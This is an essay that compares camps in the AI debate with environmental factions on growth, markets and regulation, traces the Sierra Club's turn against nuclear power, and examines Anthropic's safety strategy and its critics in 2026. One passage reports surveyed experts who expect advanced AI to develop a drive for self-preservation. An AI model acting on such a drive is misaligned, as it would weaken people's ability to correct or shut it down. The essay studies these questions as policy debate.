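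Andreessen also trusts markets much more than ecomodernists do. He thinks central planning is doomed because planners can never know enough, whereas ecomodernists count on subsidies and public research. O'Neill and colleagues, who write from the post-growth side, worry more about the accelerationists' faith in markets than about their faith in technology.

### Safety researchers as people who clean up fossil fuels

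Heninger places environmentalists in three groups on a scale of attitudes to abundant energy. Degrowth environmentalists reject it. "Alternative energy" environmentalists, who include supporters of both renewables and nuclear power, want it without fossil fuels. "Clean fossil fuel" environmentalists accept both abundant energy and fossil fuels, and work on things like scrubbers for coal plants, safer pipelines and carbon capture.

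Heninger puts safety researchers in the "clean fossil fuel" group, because they share the AI builders' hopes for AGI and mainly disagree about how hard it will be to align with human values. He finds it unsurprising when safety researchers join or start AI companies, just as he would if someone who had worked on pipeline safety founded a fracking company.

Critics of the safety camp have noticed the same resemblance. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) group many AI chief executives with some of the industry's strongest critics. They argue that both groups expect superintelligence to remove whatever would otherwise slow its effects on society. The industry's critics therefore concentrate on slowing the technology and pay less attention to how hospitals, courts or regulators might cope with it.

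The comparison best fits people who work in or near the frontier labs. It fits campaigners for a halt badly, because they have stopped trying to make the existing product cleaner. It also understates what safety researchers hope to achieve. Burning coal always releases carbon dioxide, so a scrubber that removes sulphur leaves the main problem in place, but many safety researchers think solving alignment would remove most of the danger from AI.

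Heninger would like more people to take the "alternative energy" position, which is to care about long-term progress but refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable. He suggests asking, for each problem they hope to see solved in the future, such as disease or energy, whether it would be better to work on it directly than to build an AGI to solve it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, and to avoid those that concentrate power. Like the ecomodernists, he favours growth and chooses between technologies, though he trusts central governments less than they do. But d/acc is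 mostly meant to protect against dangerous technology, and it offers no alternative to AGI.

"Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world but takes no action in it, is a closer match. O'Neill and colleagues support the idea and compare it to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures. If it worked, people could have discoveries without autonomous agents. But customers will pay for agents, much as they paid for coal when it was the cheapest fuel.

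### Safety advocates as ecomodernists

Effective altruism is one of the two movements from which the AI safety camp grew. In *On the Differences Between Ecomodernism and Effective Altruism* (2022), Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute tries to explain why he is not an effective altruist, even though he knew many who agreed with him about nearly everything. He writes that both groups favour growth, believe in science and technology, and try to reason from evidence. Every effective altruist he could remember discussing nuclear power with supported it, or at least did not oppose it by reflex. He treats someone's view of nuclear power as a good test of whether they favour abundance in general.

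Trembath then describes three disagreements between ecomodernists and effective altruists. Ecomodernists put humans first, while effective altruists give animal suffering closer to equal weight. Some effective altruists doubt that the average wild animal's life is worth living, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to return land to nature. Effective altruists also give great weight to people who may live in the distant future, and Trembath thinks nobody can know enough about that future to plan for it. He finds the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six odds of an existential catastrophe this century as suspiciously precise as climate campaigners' exact thresholds for disaster. Finally, he accuses effective altruists of disdain for institutions, which he thinks led them to welcome money from cryptocurrency donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX had just collapsed when Trembath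 wrote.

Even so, Trembath says ordinary concern for the next few decades is enough to justify investing in the control of advanced AI, without any appeal to trillions of future people.

Johannes Ackva, a former Breakthrough employee who ran a climate fund for effective altruists, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Effective Altruism Isn’t Unworkably Longtermist or Anti-Institutionalist*. He cited an August 2022 estimate that projects focused on the far future received less than a third of the movement's funding, even though its interest in them was arguably at its height. He also pointed out that effective altruists had founded or funded organisations that exist solely to change government policy, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. He attributed disdain for institutions to some technology donors rather than to the movement they gave to.

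Ackva has the stronger argument about institutions, because an organisation that lobbies for new laws and trains officials has not given up on government. But he was also uneasy about one of the supposed similarities, that effective altruism is "pro-technology", because three of the movement's main worries are AGI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons.

The match between AI safety advocates and ecomodernists is weakest in how they see technology. Ecomodernists see it mostly as the way out of an existing problem, while safety advocates see one particular technology as the problem, although they may like nearly all the others. As a result, they want opposite things from the state. Ecomodernists want regulators to make it easier to build nuclear reactors, the technology they favour most, and safety advocates want regulators to make it harder to build the next large AI model. Someone can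 support both policies without contradiction.

### "AI as normal technology" as ecomodernism

The AI group most like the ecomodernists may be outside the three main camps. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

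Their argument depends on distinguishing between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work. Each step has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories saved little until their owners redesigned them around electric motors. In medicine the limit is often safety. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

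On markets and regulation, Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the ecomodernists. They expect market forces to do much to make AI reliable, since unreliable AI is bad for business. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as the most careful company, pulled ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was about to close. But they also want safety rules where markets fail, taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and public spending on training and the electricity grid. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, add that economic incentives push researchers too far towards replacing workers, and that researchers could direct the technology towards helping workers instead. Ecomodernists similarly want the state to help choose which energy technologies get built.

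For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They reject what they call nonproliferation, such as licences to build powerful models or bans on releasing them openly, because it concentrates power in a few companies. Resilience is closer to adapting to a warmer world than to cutting emissions. Ecomodernists want adaptation too, but they agree that emissions have to fall, so the resemblance is weaker here.

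Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who takes part in the AI safety debate, shares part of this worry. In *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* (2025), she borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamists", who trust open-ended experiment, and "stasists", who want someone to control where society is heading. Toner is concerned that many safety proposals favour central control, and she asks for ways to manage the risk that leave room for experiment. Andreessen, who disagrees strongly with Toner about AI risk, also counts Postrel among his patron saints.

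#### The forecasts against the record of 2026

The gradualist position depends on its forecasts being right. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared predictions with three writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that both sides agreed AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. The three *AI 2027* writers thought it would most likely arrive between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

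A year later, some of the shared forecasts look too cautious:

- **Benchmarks:** Both sides thought AI might match the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, possibly even on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Models scored under 1% when that test launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.
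- **Science:** Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, that forecast failed within a year. Anthropic (October 2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reported that a Claude model had found the core of an algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted a hypothesis on which many other results in the field depended.
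- **Software tasks:** In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that her January prediction about the length of software task AI could complete already looked too conservative by early March.
- **Adoption:** This has gone more as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Gallup (November 2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 16% of American employees used AI daily.
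- **Security:** Narayanan and Kapoor thought that automated bug-finding would favour defenders. So far, people have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a count of 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

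Both sides made the failed forecast about science, so it does not favour either. But its failure means that the case for AI as a normal technology now depends almost entirely on slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had said from the start that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They also made two predictions of their own, that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are hard to score because, as they admitted, it is unclear how much allowance to make for small human failings such as impatience.

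By July 2026 the claim had an explicit condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. Four months later, Kapoor and colleagues put measuring self-improvement first on the agenda of their new research organisation. In their own tests, expert reviewers had firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote when left to do open-ended research.

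*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. The objection is fair, and ecomodernists similarly object that past rates of decoupling do not show what future rates will be. Narayanan and Kapoor have goals similar to those of ecomodernists, but they forecast more like degrowth advocates.

### What degrowth writers say about AI

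Degrowth advocates have also written about AI, and they don't fit Andreessen's picture or Heninger's. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, compared the two fields several years before most of the writers who now do so. Pueyo noticed that people who worried about superintelligence treated it as a technical problem and left the economic system alone. He likened them to sustainability researchers who take environmental damage seriously but look for solutions in growth, technology and markets. In effect, he criticized the safety camp for being the ecomodernists of AI.

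Pueyo then imagines that engineers have solved alignment, so that AI systems do what companies want, in an economy with almost no political limits on markets. He starts from the money that companies keep and can use to expand:

**retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − depreciation − taxes**

Companies that keep more of what they earn grow faster and displace the others. With superintelligent managers, competition therefore pushes down everything the equation subtracts. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Payments to investors disappear too, because a company that pays its owners loses ground to one that has no human owners. Without any program disobeying anyone, companies end up producing mostly for one another, and people are either absent or working for no purpose of their own.

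He finds some hope in this because the rich and powerful would lose out too, which gives them a reason to support change. He would like customers and governments to judge companies by a "common good balance sheet", which scores social and environmental performance, so that the fastest-growing company is no longer the one that wins. But the thought experiment's result depends on removing nearly every political restraint, and a state that can still tax companies could keep people fed. His remedy would also have to be nearly worldwide, because if one large country kept the old rules, its companies would outgrow everyone else's.

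O'Neill and colleagues take the safety camp's fears more seriously. They write that AI poses an existential risk that could be greater than climate change, and call for closer links between post-growth and AI safety researchers. Their proposals include "compute budgets" that limit the computing power available for AI, caps on data centres' energy use, and public or non-profit ownership of the main labs. They also want governments to favour AI that works as a tool over AI that acts as an agent. Much of this would appeal to people campaigning for a pause.

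Their central technical claim is less convincing. They argue that an AI system should "satisfice", or meet several needs well enough, because a system that maximises a single goal such as GDP might come to treat people as raw material. Pursuing a single goal without limit is dangerous, but nobody has shown how to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue *any* stated goal, and a list of human needs and planetary limits is harder to specify than GDP. A post-growth economy might reduce the pressure to hurry, but researchers there would still have to solve the alignment problem.

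These writers and the safety camp also want different futures. O'Neill and colleagues worry that radical abundance would itself make people unhappy, and they want communities to decide together how much is enough. Many safety advocates fear AI because it could deprive humanity of that abundance. The two groups could support the same limit on computing power for a while, but they would probably disagree about when to lift it.

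### Risk per unit of capability

The equation for decoupling has a counterpart in AI:

**risk = capability × risk per unit of capability**

Safety research lowers the risk from each unit of AI capability, as clean technology lowers the emissions from each unit of GDP. A pause caps capability, as degrowth caps GDP. In this comparison, safety researchers resemble ecomodernists and campaigners for a pause resemble degrowthers.

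AI capability is growing much faster than GDP, though. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If risk rises in proportion, safety researchers would have to cut the risk per unit of capability by 90% every year just to keep total risk constant. During a pause, total risk would not rise even if they made no progress. In the earlier climate example, giving up 2% annual growth only reduced the required fall in intensity from 13.0% to 11.3% a year. It is therefore consistent to think degrowth would do little for the climate and still support a pause in AI.

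The equation assumes that risk rises smoothly. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes danger as more like a threshold that technology might cross. Beyond it are "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Before anyone discovers such a recipe, more capability may add hardly any risk of this kind, but afterwards a modest further advance could be fatal. A measured average of risk per unit would not predict this, because it would be based only on the period before the discovery.

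Nielsen also doubts that alignment lowers the risk per unit as much as people hope. He argues that the basic hazard is the power AI gives to whoever directs it. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing most of humanity. Better alignment would protect people against a rogue AI, but it might also make AI more useful to such a group.

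The two terms also affect each other. Heninger thinks safety work often advances capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that alignment has been essential to selling language models. If a new technique cut the risk per unit by 30% but led companies to build and deploy 50% more capability, total risk would rise 5%, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Environmental economists call this the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient. More capability can also lower the risk per unit, as when capable AI helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. A pause would then hold back some protection along with the danger, which is close to the ecomodernist argument that growth pays for clean technology.

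Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the equation for another reason. In their account, a capable system becomes dangerous only when people give it power over something important, so they would add a term for how much power it receives. That term could stay small while capability grows. Whether it does depends mostly on how companies and armies behave, and competition gives both reasons to give AI systems more power.

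### How AI experts' opinions cluster

If the AI camps matched the environmental factions, surveys should show opinions grouping similarly. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked or studied in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and humans can always switch off a misbehaving system, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and knew more about safety research.

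The clusters overlap a good deal. Field counted two opinions as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one answer might account for as little as about 6% of the variation in the other. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

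The comparison between professions is weaker still. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship, and their reported averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety concepts, and he suggests explaining the concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the link does not show that reading about it makes anyone worry.

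Even a better survey of this kind might not show a split like the one between ecomodernists and degrowthers. Field's respondents disagreed about whether AI is a tool or something with aims of its own. Environmentalists have no such dispute, because nobody thinks a coal plant has aims. The survey also had no questions about economic growth or markets, the main subjects of dispute between the environmental factions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does consider growth, asking how high a chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for a faster-growing economy. Experts' estimates of that chance range from 0% to almost 100%, so two planners with identical views about growth could still reach opposite conclusions.

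The table rates each matching on the four points. The row on accelerationists uses Andreessen's manifesto as the example.

| Matching | Growth | The technology | Markets | Regulation | Overall fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates as degrowthers | Poor: most want abundance | Partial: both would hold something back | Poor: few safety advocates oppose markets as such | Fair: some in both groups want caps | Poor |
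| Safety researchers as "clean fossil fuel" environmentalists | Good | Good in and near the labs, poor for people who want a halt | Good: both work with the industry | Fair | Good for part of the camp |
| Safety advocates as ecomodernists | Good | Partial: their enthusiasm stops at advanced AI | Good | Poor: they want opposite things for their main technology | Fair |
| Accelerationists as ecomodernists | Partial: both want growth, but only ecomodernists want a smaller footprint | Good | Poor: ecomodernists want a strong public role | Partial: both want to build faster, but ecomodernists keep environmental rules | Partial |
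| "Normal technology" as ecomodernism | Good | Good, though it expects slower change | Good | Fair: it prefers coping with harm to capping its source | Best of the five |
| Post-growth writers on AI as degrowthers | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact, but the group is tiny |

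## Are AI labs to safety advocates what nuclear power was to environmentalists?

For decades, environmentalists have judged one another by their views on nuclear power. The ecomodernist Alex Trembath used it to test whether effective altruists favoured abundance, and many older green groups treated support for it as a sign that someone was on the wrong side. AI safety advocates now judge one another in a similar way by their views on the frontier labs. They argue about whether someone who fears advanced AI may work for a company that builds it, invest in one, or praise one as better than its rivals.

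### How the Sierra Club turned against nuclear power

In the 1950s, some leaders of the Sierra Club, a Californian conservation group, saw nuclear reactors as a way to avoid damming canyons. Schrepfer (1992) recounts in *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* that David Brower, the club's executive director, once recommended building reactors instead of a dam at Echo Park. When the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) planned a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, the club's board objected to the loss of scenery but would not argue that nuclear power was unsafe. PG&E withdrew in 1964 after learning that the reactors would sit over the San Andreas Fault.

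PG&E then bought land at Nipomo Dunes, further south, and this time it consulted conservationists first. William Siri, a biophysicist who was then the club's president, negotiated a deal in which PG&E would spare the dunes if the club accepted a plant at nearby Diablo Canyon. Siri had worked on the Manhattan Project and thought reactors would keep coal plants and dams out of wild country. High Country News' *The divide over Diablo* quotes him calling nuclear power "one of the chief long-term hopes for conservation".

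In May 1966 the board approved the bargain by nine votes to one, with two abstentions. Its members had heard that the canyon was a "treeless slot", but neither Siri nor his co-presenter had been inside it. Martin Litton, a director who had missed the meeting, had photographs of the canyon that showed otherwise. He and Frederick Eissler, the director who had voted no because he thought reactors were dangerous, soon won Brower over.

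After that, the argument was as much about loyalty as about the plant, because Siri had given PG&E the club's word and reconsidering would mean breaking it. Opponents petitioned for a referendum to let members choose between building in the canyon and leaving it alone for the time being. The board replaced this with a yes-or-no vote on a statement that began with protecting the dunes. In April 1967, members backed the board by 11,341 votes to 5,225. Schrepfer thinks the majority were mostly voting to protect the club's credibility.

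The opponents won a majority on the board in 1968 and reversed the policy. A year later, the members voted about three to one against both the reversal and Brower's candidates for the board. Brower resigned in May 1969. Diablo Canyon was not the only cause, since his critics had also accused him of overspending and ignoring the board, but both he and Siri later said the trouble began there.

Brower then founded Friends of the Earth, which made opposition to economic growth central to its programme. In 1971 it sponsored a meeting in France that called for all reactors to shut until someone could prove them safe. The Sierra Club moved more slowly, and in 1972 its board twice voted not to oppose nuclear power.

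New evidence changed the club's position over the next seven years. Federal hearings revealed that official assurances about emergency cooling systems relied on computer models that nobody had tested in a working plant. In November 1973 newspapers reported a geological fault about two and a half miles from the half-built Diablo reactors. A few months later the board voted to oppose new reactors until there were answers on safety, waste and weapons, and until governments had policies to deal with excessive energy use and "unnecessary economic growth". Better engineering could in principle meet the safety conditions but not the one about growth. In May 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the club opposed a licence for Diablo Canyon itself.

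By then, California's legislature had barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. It passed the law shortly before voters rejected Proposition 15 in June 1976. The club had supported that stricter initiative, which could have closed existing plants. The United States still has no permanent store for the waste, so the law has worked as a ban on new plants.

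By the early 1980s, an environmentalist who supported nuclear power had to justify it to other environmentalists. The referendum and the board elections had made people take sides in public. Those who felt most strongly had left for an organisation that treated opposition as a moral duty, and the Sierra Club shared activists and campaigns with it. Opposition to reactors had also become tied to other causes, including disarmament, limits to growth and distrust of official experts, so changing your mind about reactor cooling systems could look like changing sides on those causes too. Many people had made sacrifices to oppose reactors. Police arrested 1,900 protesters during a two-week blockade of Diablo Canyon in 1981.

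Opponents of the plant changed their reasons more easily than their position. In 1966 they argued mostly about the coast, and in the 1970s about earthquakes and meltdowns. By 2022 they also cited the cost of nuclear power and the rapid growth of solar power and batteries. One would expect this pattern if opposing the plant were a badge of loyalty, but it is weak evidence, because some of the later reasons, such as the growth of cheap solar power, were good.

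### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany took the same position further. Protesters occupied a reactor site at Wyhl for months in the 1970s and stopped the plant, and the Californians who blockaded Diablo Canyon copied their methods. The Green party grew partly out of this movement. A government that included the Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 and closed several reactors almost immediately. The last three closed in April 2023.

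The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the closures that followed Fukushima by using hourly data to model how each power station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the benefit of avoiding accidents and waste was far smaller than the cost.

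Defenders of the phase-out can reply that it helped win public support for Germany's large wind and solar subsidies, which the comparison largely assumes would have existed anyway. That might reduce the long-run harm, but it would not help the people who breathed the extra coal smoke in the meantime.

### Who changed their minds about nuclear power

Climate change gave environmentalists a new reason to keep reactors open, but for a while this made little difference at Diablo Canyon. In 2016 PG&E announced that it would close the plant by 2025, under a plan that environmental groups and unions supported. Friends of the Earth includes Diablo Canyon in its *Victory Stories* among the reactors it helped to shut down.

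In August 2020 a heatwave caused rolling blackouts in California, and people began to ask what would happen without Diablo Canyon, the state's largest power station. A 2021 report by researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that keeping the nuclear plant open would save billions of dollars and cut emissions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had once expected the plant to close and seen good reasons for it, asked the legislature to keep it open. In 2022 lawmakers lent PG&E, the plant's owner, $1.4 billion to run it until 2030.

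High Country News reports that Friends of the Earth, Sierra Club California and the Natural Resources Defense Council still wanted the plant to close, and that its defenders included the Breakthrough Institute, Mothers for Nuclear and Generation Atomic. Most of the old organisations had kept their position, and the pressure to change it came mostly from newer groups that had never held it. Another newcomer is WePlanet, a European network that supports nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In 2023 it backed Ia Anstoot, a young Swedish activist who publicly asked Greenpeace to drop its opposition to nuclear power.

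Some established groups did change their position, including Finland's Green party, which endorsed nuclear power as sustainable in 2022. Finland was already building reactors and had nearly finished a permanent store for the waste, so two of the usual objections were weaker there. The party was also in government, which makes it harder to ignore where electricity comes from.

By 2025 governments were moving the same way. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May, and the World Bank ended its ban on financing nuclear power in June. Diablo Canyon is still running after its original licences expired. California's coastal regulator approved its continued operation in December 2025, after PG&E agreed to conserve thousands of acres nearby, a bargain similar to the one Siri had supported.

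### Tegmark's two camps

Until recently, AI safety advocates treated a job at a frontier lab as a normal career choice. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, recommended such jobs. Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both major donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn accepts that it is fair to ask why someone who worries about AI would invest in it, though he thinks AI would have arrived about as fast without his money. Safety researchers have also continued to join labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, after almost seven years investigating AI risk for the camp's largest funder.

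In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argued that the safety community had split in two. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it should be their own company or country. Camp B does not want anyone to race. He added that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines.

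Two public statements seemed to show the split. The 2023 statement on extinction risk called for making the danger a global priority but named no policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). In October 2025, Tegmark's institute published a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both statements. Tegmark invited the chief executives of the American frontier labs to sign the second, but none did.

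Who signed the statement depended heavily on its wording, as the vote in the Sierra Club's referendum had. Some people who worked at the labs objected that nobody had defined superintelligence, or that a ban would drive research into secrecy. Others disliked making a technical decision depend on public approval. Tegmark replied that legislators could settle the definitions once there was political will for a ban. Many laws come about that way, but leaving the definitions until later also means that refusing to sign doesn't prove someone wants a race. Tegmark also mentioned an employee of a leading company who agreed with the statement but was afraid to sign it.

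*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by an alignment researcher who is pessimistic about the technical problem, calls Tegmark's division counterproductive and proposes two plans instead. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can work on Plan 2 and still hope for Plan 1. The author thinks Plan 2 gets much more money, so even people with more faith in Plan 2 might do more good by supporting Plan 1. The author worries that asking people which side they are on will push sincere Plan 2 researchers closer to colleagues who mainly want status and have talked themselves into racing.

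Others who discussed the two plans thought this was too generous. If nobody can stop the race, a lab has a reason to speed up so it can win, and speeding up makes Plan 1 harder. One defender of Tegmark's division said the old alliance had hidden a conflict between people who want to prevent superintelligence for now and people building it.

Events in 2026 made the camps harder to tell apart. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Dario Amodei and Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Nearly half of them worked at Anthropic, and were asking for something close to Plan 1 while their employer carried out Plan 2. Tegmark's division describes a real disagreement about whether a lab should keep building while it waits for an agreement, but it is a poor guide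 to what people would accept if everyone else stopped too.

### The case for a careful lab

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The idea is that if a company at the frontier shows it can build AI responsibly and still make money, its rivals will face pressure to copy its safety practices. He argues that this works much better for a company with leading models than for one that is behind.

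A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab is first to build superintelligence, and 10% if a careful lab is. If the careful lab has a one-in-four chance of being first, the total risk is:

**0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%**

The careful lab has lowered the risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if its entry as another competitor makes every lab hurry, and this adds three percentage points, the total is 20.5% and the world would have been safer without it. If its example leads rivals to improve, the 20% baseline also falls. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

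The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. If even a careful lab would fail 18% of the time, its presence lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, before counting any harm from the extra competition. People who expect alignment to be very hard therefore have little reason to care which lab is most careful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe its methods can solve the problem, while people who think the problem goes well beyond those methods see grim prospects at every lab.

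*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then pausing and using its lead to work on alignment. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some rivals' safety practices and that commercial success brings political influence. But CA23 expects the company's lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for alignment research.

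### How Anthropic lost some of its allies

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitments to do this unilaterally. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A promise to stop alone may do little good if less careful companies carry on. But the promise gave outsiders a good reason to trust a company building something it considered dangerous. Without it, they have to rely more on the judgement of people who profit from continuing.

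Anthropic got more of the blame for weakening old promises because it had asked for more trust, but other labs had weakened theirs too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed those bans.

In October Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings. Mowshowitz reproduces it. The list included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the new scaling policy. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill, shared by Anthropic with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

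Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, built strict filters against biological weapons, delayed the release of its Mythos model, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He called the spending on computing power ordinary business, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and two other items better. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions were costly, but thinks that other considerations compelled the company to make several of them.

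In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs explains that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz was not reassured, since a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would settle for.

The quarrel became much more public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, which had also organised the 2023 statement, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

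Tegmark signed, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the leaders of several campaigns for a pause. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who has long worked on the harms AI already does, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the organiser Dan Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Verdon presumably does not want Anthropic to slow down for safety's sake, so his signature shows how many enemies the company has but is little evidence of whether the safety camp's criticisms are right.

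Other evidence confirms the split within the camp. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained committed to showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. At the end of the month, Anthropic also announced a delay in training its next model.

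*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares's own essay, is more careful than the statement he signed. He says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. That is a better test than whether someone works at a lab, because Anthropic could pass it. Amodei's public calls for a slowdown count in the company's favour, but the draft bill counts against the company, since Mowshowitz thinks the bill was not clearly better than no law.

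### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A reactor can replace a coal plant, but a frontier lab offers no substitute for advanced AI. Jarvis and his colleagues could estimate the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out because customers wanted roughly the same amount of electricity whether or not the reactors ran, so other power plants had to supply it. At best, a frontier lab's models replace those of a less careful company, but demand for AI isn't fixed, so one lab's work doesn't necessarily reduce another's. A new competitor might take customers from its rivals while also pushing them to train larger models sooner.

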